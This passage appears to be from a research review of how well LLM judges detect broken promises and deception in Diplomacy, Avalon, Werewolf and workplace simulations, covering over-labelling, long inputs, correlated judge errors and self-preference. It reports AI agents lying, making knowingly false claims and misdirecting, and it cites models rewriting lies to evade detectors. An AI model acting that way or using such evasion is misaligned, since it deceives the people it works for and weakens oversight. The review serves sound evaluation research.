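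Extra text does less harm when the judge doesn't have to find the relevant passage itself. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), judges decided whether a particular request or reply was safe, and adding irrelevant material barely changed most of their F-scores. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), performance depended on where in the debate an argument appeared, but worked examples and step-by-step reasoning evened out the differences. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) argues that a larger input limit doesn't necessarily make long logs easier to analyse, because the judge still has to search them for evidence.

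For broken promises, this suggests that long inputs are most likely to cause errors when a judge has to find every promise in a game, or the one message that cancelled a promise. Errors should be much less likely when the judge gets the promise and the relevant orders side by side.

### The missing experiment

That is an inference from other tasks, because no study has varied the window or the transcript length while a judge labelled broken promises. A first test would be easy to run, since Yao, Zou and Hawkins released their games. Researchers could have the same judge label all 2,880 rounds again, one round at a time, and count how many verdicts on abandoned agreements change. This would show whether the window affects the verdicts, but not which verdicts are right.

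A fuller experiment would separate missing evidence from buried evidence. Researchers could start with 100 promises about specific moves, each with a reference label of "broken", and give every transcript a twin in which only the final order differs, so that the player keeps the promise. Half of the promises should include a renegotiation. The researchers would then change two things separately:

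- To test missing evidence, they would show the judge the next orders only, then all orders until the promise expires, then those orders plus every message between the two players.
- To test buried evidence, they would keep all of that material and add other players' conversations until the input reached 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, with the promise near the start, in the middle or near the end.

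For each version, they would report how often the judge flags the broken promises and how often it flags the matching kept ones. Both rates are needed because a judge that flags more of both kinds of promise as the input grows would have higher recall, even if it were no better at telling them apart. The second test has 12 versions of 200 transcripts, so each judge would process about 127 million tokens. If a judge flagged 90% of the broken promises in one version, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly plus or minus six percentage points, which is narrow enough to detect a large effect of length but not a small one.

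### Shortening the input without losing evidence

One remedy is to split the transcript and judge each turn separately. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of splitting the hand-built system's logs.

| Method | Tokens used | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Repeatedly choosing one half of the log | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| One step at a time | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
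| Full log to find the agent, then that agent's steps | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

Judging the log step by step used five times as many tokens as reading it in full and made the judge worse at finding the right agent, partly because it had to stop at the first step it thought was wrong. The gains in finding the right step are also less certain than they look. The percentages fit a set of about 57 logs, so the full-log method found the right step in two or three of them, the step-by-step method in four or five, and the combined method in seven. Splitting a Diplomacy game by turn would also bring back the hidden-evidence problem, unless the judge could still see the promises made in earlier turns.

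A running list of open promises can do that. Each entry would record the speaker, the listener, the exact words, the orders that would keep or break the promise, and the turn in which it expires. After every turn, the judge would add new promises, change or close old ones, and check the rest against the orders. In the example above, the list would contain "no attack on Germany, turns 1 to 3" after the first turn. After the second turn, the part covering turn 3 would become "no attack on Munich", and the judge would need only that line and the orders to label the attack correctly.

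A mistake in a list carries over to later turns. If the judge updates an entry correctly 98% of the time and never fixes an error, about 18% of the entries that stay open for ten turns will be wrong by the end. Keeping the original messages alongside each entry lets a later check catch some of these errors. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), a memory system for group conversations, stores verbatim messages next to its notes on each person. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds an index whose entries link back to the log, and a second step checks the index before the judge uses it. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes a ledger for monitoring agents, after finding that ordinary judges' suspicions became misleading on long inputs. None of these systems tracks promises, and good notes don't guarantee good answers. In one *SpeakerMem-R1* test of 305 questions, accuracy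 was only 71% even when a large model wrote the notes. Building and searching the notes also takes extra computation.

The simplest remedy is to retrieve only the messages between the player who made the promise and the player who received it. A program can do this from the sender and recipient fields, without a language model. Seven players form 21 pairs, so if the messages in the 105,000-token game were all private and evenly spread, each pair would account for about 5,000 tokens. For a promise about moves, the pair's messages and orders up to the turn in which the promise expires would include nearly everything needed to label it, because a speaker normally has to withdraw a promise by telling the listener.

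This filter drops public announcements unless the program adds them back. It also drops messages from third parties, such as England telling France that Germany no longer wants its support. These messages rarely change whether a promise was broken, but they matter for three-way alliances and for studies of motive, so a judge may need to search more of the transcript in those cases.

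## Do judges report too much deception?

A judge can see the whole conversation and still report deception where there was none. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether each of 1,000 Diplomacy messages was deceptive. It flagged 45.5% of them, although the people who wrote the messages had marked only 8% as lies. Flagging a behaviour more often than the reference labels support is called over-labelling. However, this was an unusual test of a weak model, and other judges have reported too little deception.

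### Nearly half of all messages flagged

The messages came from the Peskov games. For each message, the judge received the board positions, the conversation and a list of predicted orders for the sender. These were the orders Cicero would have given in the sender's place without reading any messages. The judge had to answer "Truthful" or "Deceptive".

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, telling the judge to check one at a time whether the predicted orders fitted the sender's message. A message counted as deceptive if at least as many orders clashed with it as fitted it.

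Finally, they trained their own detector. It converts a proposal into orders and uses Cicero's estimates of future rewards to calculate three numbers. Let R(x, y) be the recipient's expected reward when the recipient does x and the proposer does y, and let P(x, y) be the proposer's expected reward in the same case.

- Bait = R(follow, keep) − R(own plan, keep). This is what the recipient gains by following an honest proposal.
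- Switch = R(follow, keep) − R(follow, betray). This is what the recipient loses if the proposer then betrays them.
- Edge = P(follow, betray) − P(own plan, betray). This is what the proposer gains when the victim follows the proposal.

A small neural network combines these numbers with an encoding of the message's wording. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Messages flagged | Lies among them | Precision | Recall |
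|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, asked directly | 455 | 43 | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Random flagging at the same rate | 455 | 36 | 0.080 | 0.455 |
| Judge, comparing orders | about 34 | 5 | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Trained detector | 20 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.238 |

When asked directly, the judge flagged 54% of the lies and 45% of the truthful messages. With only 80 lies, that gap could be chance. The judge raised 412 false alarms and found about seven more lies than random flagging would have. Kappa works out to 0.03. The judge's recall matches 43 of 78 lies rather than 43 of 80, so it may have given no usable answer for two of them.

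The stricter prompt cut the false alarms to about 29, but it also missed nearly all the lies. The detector was almost always right when it flagged a message, but it missed 61 of the 80 lies, including 41 for which it had no proposal about moves to evaluate. That trade-off suits its intended use of warning a player about a suspicious offer, but not research into how often people lie. The true rate was 8%, while the judge's labels would have given a rate of 45.5% and the detector's flags 2%.

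The pattern was similar on messages from a much larger collection of games between people and Cicero. Asked directly, the judge flagged 41.3% of them, too many for human reviewers to check. If 5% of the messages were lies, as in the Peskov games as a whole, at most about 12% of its flags could have been correct, even if it had caught every lie. With the stricter prompt, the judge flagged 6.6% of messages, and reviewers confirmed 28.2% of those flags. The detector flagged 1.4%, and reviewers confirmed 72.7% of those. Recall is unknown because the reviewers checked only flagged messages.

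### A harder task than checking a promise

These results are poor evidence about a judge that compares promises with the orders players actually gave. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the judges in most recent studies, and it worked from Cicero's predicted orders instead of the actual ones. Those predictions show what a strong player might do, and a sender can do something else without deceiving anyone.

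The sample prompt in the paper shows how predicted orders can mislead a judge. Italy has asked Austria for support into Greece, but the predicted orders send one Italian army to Albania and another from Venice into Trieste, where Austria has a fleet. A judge that treats these orders as Italy's real plan has good reason to answer "Deceptive", whatever Italy went on to order. The prompt also requires the judge to count an order as misaligned if it takes unnecessary risks or adds little to the position, so the judge can mistake weak play for dishonesty.

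The reference labels create a different problem because they cover every kind of lie. Many lies don't mention a move, so comparing orders can't reveal them. If a player made a promise honestly and later changed their mind, a judge that predicted the change would have been counted as raising a false alarm.

For the second collection, the reviewers compared the sender's commitments with the final orders, which is much closer to checking for a broken promise. The stricter prompt's precision was almost twice as high as on the first collection. The change in reference labels may partly explain this, but the messages were different too.

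Wongkamjan and colleagues in effect tested whether a judge could predict a lie before the orders were known. People also find this hard, as the games with Cicero showed. A judge that labels broken promises after the turn has a much easier job because it can look up what happened.

### Why a few false alarms matter so much

Even a good judge will over-label when the behaviour it looks for is rare. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then

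precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

Suppose a judge labels 2,000 messages, of which 100 (5%) are lies, and catches 80 of them.

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 380 | 23.0% | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 190 | 13.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.98 | 38 | 5.9% | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 5.0% | 0.81 |

Even when a judge clears 95% of honest messages (a specificity of 0.95), more than half of its accusations are wrong. Better recall would hardly improve precision. With a specificity of 0.80, a judge that caught all 100 lies would have a precision of only 0.21. The Llama judge's specificity was even lower, at about 0.55.

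The reported rate is too high whenever false alarms outnumber missed cases, which happens when

(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) > *b*(1 − *r*)

If recall and specificity are both 0.80, the judge reports too much deception when the true rate is below 50% and too little when it is above. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on whether the denominator is all messages or only promises. Lies are rare among all messages, but broken promises are common among promises, at least by Duffy and colleagues' count. If the true rate were 40%, a judge with these scores would report 44%, and its precision would be 0.73. At a true rate of 5%, it would report 23%.

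A pipeline that first finds promises and then checks them is therefore less exposed to this problem in its second step. The first step still needs high specificity, because most messages aren't promises. If researchers know how often the judge raises false alarms, they can correct the reported rate, but they still won't know which accusations are wrong.

### Why honest messages look suspicious

Judges raise many false alarms because they treat any mismatch as intentional. In one of the 412 cases, France told another player that it was supporting a fleet from the Tyrrhenian Sea into the Western Mediterranean. Cicero predicted that a French army in Munich would hold its position. The judge misread this as an attack on Germany and concluded that France had contradicted itself, although an army in Munich has nothing to do with a fleet movement off Spain.

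Other pipelines build the same assumption into their definitions. The "lie judge" in *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, flags claims that contradict the facts of the scenario, so a negotiator who misremembers a figure counts as a liar. The title of *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a related fault, in which the judge blamed agents for errors they were only reporting. A Diplomacy judge could wrongly blame France in the same way if France told Germany, "England says the Channel will be empty", and England then moved there. Even a real broken promise is weak evidence of a lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports that the models in its games mostly broke promises because they chose the better payoff without reflection, rather than because they planned to deceive.

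The wording of the question can also make a judge more suspicious. The Llama prompt asked whether Italy was being deceptive and then told the judge to "highlight any potentially deceptive content", which invites it to find some. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared similar questions, including one that had a judge rate how deceptive an utterance was from 1 to 5, with a less direct measure. In a conversation about a house for sale, for example, a model stated after each turn what the listener now believed, and the researchers measured how far those beliefs were from the facts. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than any of the direct questions did. It still can't distinguish lies from mistakes, because an honest speaker with wrong information also leaves the listener with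 false beliefs.

Background material can also shift a judge's answers. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 material on different psychological theories. Truth-default theory holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, and models given material on it generally labelled more messages truthful, whether or not they were. The verifiability approach treats a lack of checkable detail as a warning sign, and retrieving material on it made the models more likely to answer "lie" on four of five datasets. A researcher who fills a judge's prompt with advice on spotting liars may therefore raise the reported betrayal rate without making the labels more accurate.

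Some suspicion arises because ordinary bargaining in the game can look deceptive. Players make offers that would benefit themselves, keep their options open and say no more than they need to. Even the trained detector made this mistake once, in its only false alarm. Germany had suggested a move to Russia and promised not to interfere, and it kept that promise although it could have gained by betraying Russia that turn. Such opportunities are common in Diplomacy, so a judge that treats them as evidence of deception will wrongly flag many honest players.

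### Little to go on in the text

A judge with no orders to check has to rely on a message's wording, which often contains no sign of deception. In the Peskov games, Russia told Turkey that it would move from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Russia had marked the message as a lie, but an honest ally could have written the same words.

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people write arguments for given statements and report whether they believed those statements. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Commonly proposed signs of lying, such as using "I" less or giving vaguer detail, barely correlated with the labels. Both trained classifiers and language models performed close to chance, although some did well on older deception datasets. The researchers suspect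 that those datasets contain accidental patterns that reveal which texts are deceptive.

Cues in games can be just as unreliable. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 Chinese games of Werewolf played by language models. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and the rest try to identify them. Ordinary wolves used more words expressing certainty than ordinary villagers did, but also more words expressing uncertainty, so neither a confident nor a hesitant tone would identify them. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their dictionary. Five judges tried to tell from single utterances whether the speaker was a wolf, and they were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A wolf may also tell the truth, so these figures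 don't measure how well the judges detect lies.

If the text contains few useful cues, the share of messages a judge flags is a poor measure of how often players deceive. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,384 messages from Avalon, a hidden-role game in which both sides have reasons to lie. About 82% of the messages were truthful. The judge labelled them once in isolation and once with the game's earlier messages. The last three columns show rates calculated from the paper's published scores.

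| What the judge saw | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share flagged | Lies flagged | Truthful messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 0.378 | 0.520 | 71% | 74% | 70% |
| Message and earlier dialogue | 0.695 | 0.525 | 22% | 26% | 21% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so 0.5 is chance level. Adding the history made the judge flag fewer messages as lies, but it was no better at telling lies from truthful messages. Its accuracy rose because most messages were true (answering "true" every time would have scored 0.82). Clay and colleagues present this rise as a benefit of the added history. With the history, the judge flagged 22% of messages, close to the 18% that were lies, but only about one in five of those flags was right, which is hardly better than picking messages at random.

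### Judges that flag about the right amount, or too little

Some newer judges have done far better at avoiding over-labelling on tasks with more evidence. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one language model complete a series of 14 consulting tasks for another, which acted as its supervisor. GPT-5 then audited every round with access to the complete history. An expert spent three hours checking one run of 16 rounds and disagreed with the auditor on only one round. In that round, the consultant had cited a source for a way of measuring success and proposed a target that wasn't in the source. The auditor labelled this falsification, but the expert considered it an ordinary suggestion.

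The auditor also distinguished sensibly between errors and lies. It did not count a small arithmetic mistake as a lie, but it flagged a figure that was inflated tenfold and backed up with a false formula. One disagreement in 16 is compatible with a true disagreement rate from 1% to 28%, so a larger check of 155 rounds from ten runs is more informative. In that check, the auditor's labels had a kappa of 0.73 with those of three experts, but kappa doesn't show whether the disagreements were mostly false alarms or misses.

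The auditor's prompt allows it to report deception only when there is a "plausible intent to mislead for advantage". This safeguard is useful in an office simulation but would be less useful in Diplomacy. Xu and colleagues argue that because their scenarios reward deception, a deviation related to that reward counts as strategic. Diplomacy players nearly always have something to gain from a betrayal, so by the same reasoning a forgotten promise or a mistyped order would count as a lie whenever it helped the player.

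This auditor also flagged more deception when it had more context, the opposite of what happened in Avalon. Across four models, the share of rounds it flagged was on average 7.1 percentage points higher with the full history than when it judged single steps. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the history reveals delayed deception. That is plausible, and they give examples, but confirming it would require reference labels for the extra cases.

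A judge that can read a model's reasoning has an even easier task. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Nano compare each model's reasoning and answer with the correct response. Their rubric excludes ordinary errors and requires a "not deceptive" label when the evidence is insufficient. Against human labels, the judge had a precision of 0.944 and a recall of 0.889, so it flagged slightly fewer responses than people did. On 100 ethical dilemmas, it flagged at most 1% of answers when the models were told to answer correctly, and 64% to 100% when they were told to give a false answer. If the answers in the first group were all honest, the judge's specificity on them was about 0.99, the level that the table above shows is needed for rare behaviour.

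Two judges mentioned earlier were also close to human coders. Gemini flagged abandoned agreements in the resource game about as often as people did, and in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, people rejected only 9.3% of GPT-5.1's lie labels.

Other judges report too little deception. The first four models that Velutharambath and colleagues tried all labelled most arguments in the researchers' new collections truthful when given a simple prompt. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that flagged nearly half of all Diplomacy messages. When prompted to reason step by step, the smaller models shifted towards "deceptive", but GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama leaned towards "truthful" with every type of prompt. Step-by-step reasoning may improve a judge in other ways, but anyone who adds it should recheck how often the judge flags deception.

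The models' explanations suggest that this trust arose partly because they often treated factual correctness and personal opinions as signs of honesty. One of the Werewolf judges was also cautious, missing at least 30% of the wolves' utterances. Fluent writing may lead judges to miss more deception. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrote lies to get them past an automated detector and succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people. A judge that relies on tone could therefore be too harsh on a clumsy human player and too lenient on a fluent machine.

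### Label the act first and the intent second

A judge that answers "Was this deceptive?" has to decide what happened and why in a single step. Asking about these separately makes it harder for a suspicion about motive to influence the judgment of what happened. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) separates the two questions for agents in a simulated workplace.

Each agent represented an employee and had to divide tasks among colleagues. Alice and Carol both privately refused to work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to. Their agents knew this, had instructions not to reveal it and came under repeated pressure to explain why they wanted the task without Bob. Each of the two agents had also read messages in which its employee said she was unprepared for that task.

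GPT-6.1 Sol judged the transcripts in two stages. In the first, it received everything an agent had read, done and written, but not the agent's reasoning. It could report a false claim only if the agent had already read something that contradicted the claim, and it had to quote both. It used the label "misdirection" when an agent argued from true facts that were not the agent's real reason.

In the second stage, the judge saw the agent's reasoning up to the moment it sent the flagged message, but could not reconsider the first verdict. For a false claim, it decided only whether the agent had recognised beforehand that the claim was false or that it couldn't verify it. For example, one agent reasoned that "fake confidence" in the task was fine, then wrote that this was where its employee would be useful "from day one". For misdirection, the judge looked for signs that the agent knew it was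 giving a substitute reason. If it found none, the label became "no deception", which protects an agent that sincerely raises a real scheduling problem from being labelled deceptive. The judge labelled each agent three times, and the majority decided.

The deception rate depends heavily on which labels count as deception. Of the 135 open-model agents that tried to avoid Bob, 20 (15%) made a false claim they had recognised as false. Another 21 made a false claim without recognising it as false, for a total of 41 (30%). Adding the 66 that only misdirected gives 107 (79%). A single question about deception could have produced any of these figures.

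People reviewed every case that the judge labelled a false claim or misdirection, which should have removed many false alarms. Taraz and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some cases. The second stage also depends on the models' reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading and was not available for the closed models. In 18 of the 20 recognised false claims, the agent argued away the objection before sending the message. When the researchers added an instruction never to lie, the number of *unrecognised* false claims rose from 9 to 16 among 100 agents, while the total hardly changed. Counting only recognised falsehoods could have made this look like an improvement in honesty.

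The same division would work for promises in Diplomacy. The first judge would see the promise, any later withdrawal and the orders, but not the player's private notes, and would label the promise kept or broken. A second judge would then read the notes on the broken promises and use their timing to separate lies from changes of mind. If the notes don't show which it was, the right label is "unknown", because a lack of evidence in the notes doesn't prove that the player was honest.

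This procedure would miss lies where the player kept the promise anyway, such as when a planned betrayal was abandoned at the last moment, so a study of lying would have to run the second judge on kept promises as well. The second judge's labels would also be less certain than the first's. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three people classified the type of deception in 24 game runs, and their agreement was only 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. That score is usually considered good enough only for tentative conclusions. The betrayal rate should therefore come from the first judge alone, with the share of proven lies reported separately as a minimum.

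## Do judges share the blind spots of the players they judge?

Researchers can catch a judge's false accusations by rereading them, but they are less likely to catch broken promises it labels as kept, because few reread the promises it didn't flag. A judge can miss a broken promise by repeating the player's mistake. Suppose a player misreads a rule, the map or a phrase, and so breaks a promise it believes it has kept. A judge that misreads the same thing in the same way will agree with the player. This shared blind spot requires no intention from either model, unlike one model covering for another.

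### A support order that helps nobody

An English army occupies Belgium, and Germany wants to attack it from the Ruhr. France promises, "Burgundy will back your attack on Belgium." Germany orders A Ruh–Bel and France orders A Bur S A Ruh. The game software accepts the French order, unlike the invalid orders that may explain some of the broken promises in Duffy and colleagues' tracker. But the French order supports the army in the Ruhr only if that army stays where it is, and Germany has ordered it to move. Germany's attack is therefore unsupported and fails. France would have kept its promise by ordering A Bur S A Ruh–Bel.

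Suppose the model playing France treats support as helping a unit whatever that unit does. France then breaks its promise by mistake, which still counts as breaking it under the definition used here. A judge that makes the same mistake would match the promise to support Germany's army with an order supporting Germany's army, and label the promise kept. The failed attack would not necessarily reveal the error, since a properly supported attack also fails if England has enough support of its own. Adding two more judges that make the same mistake would not help, because they would give the same wrong label. A sentence in the judge's prompt explaining the difference between supporting a hold and supporting a move would probably fix this, but a researcher would have to notice the problem first.

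Shared blind spots can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each break 10 of 40 promises, including four by mistake. The first model's mistakes are useless supports, while the second's come from confusing provinces. A judge that shares only the first model's misreading misses those four broken promises, so it reports a betrayal rate of 15% for the first model and 25% for the second, although both rates are 25%.

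### Mutual defection described as cooperation

A real misreading of this kind appears in a much simpler game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play against each other. Each player chose Option A (defection) or Option B (cooperation). Each received 2 or 5 penalty points for mutual cooperation, depending on the version of the game, and 6 or 8 for mutual defection. The researchers told the players how the previous round had ended, and each player could then send a short apology before choosing again.

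In trial 2884, both players were Claude Opus 4.8. One wrote, "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward to minimize our penalties." The other wrote, "Let's both play OptionA next and settle into cooperation." Neither had seen the other's message. Both had the table of penalties, but both described Option A, which was defection, as cooperation. Both then played it.

No judge labelled this exchange, but a judge with the same reading would record two promises to cooperate, both kept. The same misreading would produce the opposite error in trial 612, where one Claude player proposed that both play Option A, added "I'll cooperate next round" and then played Option B.

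| Trial | Promise | Choice | Verdict from the penalties | Verdict if the judge takes Option A for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2884, both players | To cooperate | Option A | Broken | Kept |
| 612, second player | To cooperate | Option B | Kept | Broken |

In trial 2884, both players named Option A and both played it, so a coder could reasonably say that they kept their promise and merely described it wrongly. A program that compared only the names of the options would also count the promise as kept. The table of penalties shows that their agreement "to cooperate" led to mutual defection, so a judge needs the table and an instruction to check the players' description against it.

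Ufeoshi and colleagues picked these exchanges as illustrations, so they can't show how common the mistake is. But the mistake was not limited to Claude. In 30 trials of a second experiment, Mistral Large 3 had cooperated while its opponent defected. An automatic classifier classified Mistral's explanations in all 30 as encouraging both players to choose Option A next. Mistral then chose it every time, while its opponent cooperated in 21 of the trials. This could be a misreading or a way of exploiting the opponent, and the researchers could not tell which.

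### How often models make the same mistake

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. Pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

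Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would share errors more often than if they chose wrong answers at random. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise these figures, since two models that were both right would count as sharing an error. But neither effect explains why some pairs agreed much more than others. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

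Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, so the grader marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had chosen the same one. As a result, each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those related to it. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

When grading only compares answers, the judge has no chance to notice a mistake by reading it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic test in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges read written answers from 39 models and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. The researchers separately measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Their measure corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but bases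 the expected level of chance agreement on the two models' accuracy.

Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made mistakes that were more similar to each other's.

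Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

These results probably carry over to some broken promises better than to others. The judges in both studies had to know the answer to a hard question, whereas a Diplomacy judge has the promise and the orders in front of it. If a player forgot its promise or typed the wrong province, the judge has no particular reason to make the same mistake, because it isn't doing the player's task. But if the player misunderstood how support works or what "cover Munich" commits it to, the judge has to interpret the same rule or phrase, and a similar model may well interpret it the same way.

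### Why three judges may be little better than one

Researchers often use several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each mislabel 20% of promises and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they always make the same errors.

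Real judges fall somewhere in between. A simple model treats a fraction *c* of the promises as ones on which all the judges give the same verdict, right or wrong, and the rest as ones on which they err independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then *c*, and

error of the majority = 0.20*c* + (1 − *c*) × (error with independent judges)

| Correlation between errors | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
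|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.39 | 20% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.56 | 20% | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.56, adding more judges would never bring the error rate below 11.2%, because voting can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

The two middle rows use correlations from recent studies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, where the judges had to pick the better one. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

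effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For these three judges, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.41. The judges were right on 92% of the pairs on average, and their majority vote was right on 93.3%. The majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would have been right on about 98%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right on 68.0%, compared with 71% for the average judge. This can happen when two judges share a mistake and outvote a third that is right.

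Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. Among the six frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, partly because weaker judges make more mistakes. Adding five small judges to the six frontier ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the second. But on the first dataset, the three strongest judges still did better by themselves.

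*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.39, using nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

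Deciding whether two sentences contradict each other is similar to deciding whether an order contradicts a promise, so the panel's shared errors matter here. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", a label people gave to only 16.5% of all items. If judges have the same tendency when comparing promises with orders, a panel would agree on betrayals that people don't see, which is the opposite of the error in the Belgium example. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, when all nine judges gave the same answer, it matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

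Panels can also mislead if researchers count each judge's vote as a separate observation. When three judges label 100 promises, the researcher has 300 votes but evidence about only 100 promises. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was better than another. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

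### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement between judges is more informative because at least one of the labels must be wrong, as with repeated runs. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case. In its simulation of New York, "Blue" agents try to reach a destination while "Red" agents, whose identity is hidden, try to talk them into passing billboards. Three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4-nano, Mistral Large and Step 3.5 Flash) read the Blue agents' routes and private reasoning and gave each agent two scores from 1 to 5. The judges' agreement on the 200 routes that all three scored was as follows.

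| Score | Krippendorff's alpha | Kappa between pairs of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 0.648 | 0.619 to 0.757 |
| Susceptibility to manipulation | 0.204 | 0.127 to 0.302 |

The judges disagree so much in the second row that no single judge's susceptibility scores can be relied on. Sinha and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of telling a harmless detour from a successful manipulation. Their definition may also have contributed, because it describes susceptibility as the extent to which an agent *resists* distraction. If the judges' prompt used the same wording, one judge could have given a 5 to an agent that another gave a 1.

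The first row doesn't show that the goal-directedness scores are right. The judges read each agent's reasoning as well as its route, so all three might have given high scores to agents that explained a poor route well. The researchers had no human labels to test this with, because they considered the transcripts too long and complex to label by hand at scale. They use the scores only to describe patterns of behaviour. Their main results come from the simulation's record of where each agent went, which doesn't depend on any judge.

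A panel judging broken promises is therefore most useful for finding cases that a person should read. Unanimous verdicts also need spot checks, preferably against a source that doesn't share the judges' interpretation, such as a program that applies the rules.

### Favouring relatives is a different problem

A judge may also be lenient towards text written by itself or a related model, which is called self-preference. This can look just like a shared blind spot in the results, since both make the judge too lenient towards models in its own family. If an unrelated model had written the same message and given the same useless support order, a judge with self-preference would be stricter, while a judge that misunderstands support orders would make the same mistake again.

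Self-preference is hard to measure because models from the judge's own family may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that account for this by using tasks with checkable answers or by adjusting for text quality. Several of these studies still found that judges favoured models from their own family.

*PieArena* provides the most relevant evidence on negotiation. Eight judges counted lies in the same negotiations between 13 models, without being told which models had taken part. *PieArena* compared each judge's counts for negotiators from its own model family with the other judges' counts for the same negotiators, adjusting for each judge's overall strictness.

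| Judges | Lies counted for their own family, per 100 messages, relative to other judges |
|---|---|
| GPT | 6.3 more |
| Gemini | No clear difference |
| Claude | 3.4 fewer |
| Grok | 7.8 fewer |

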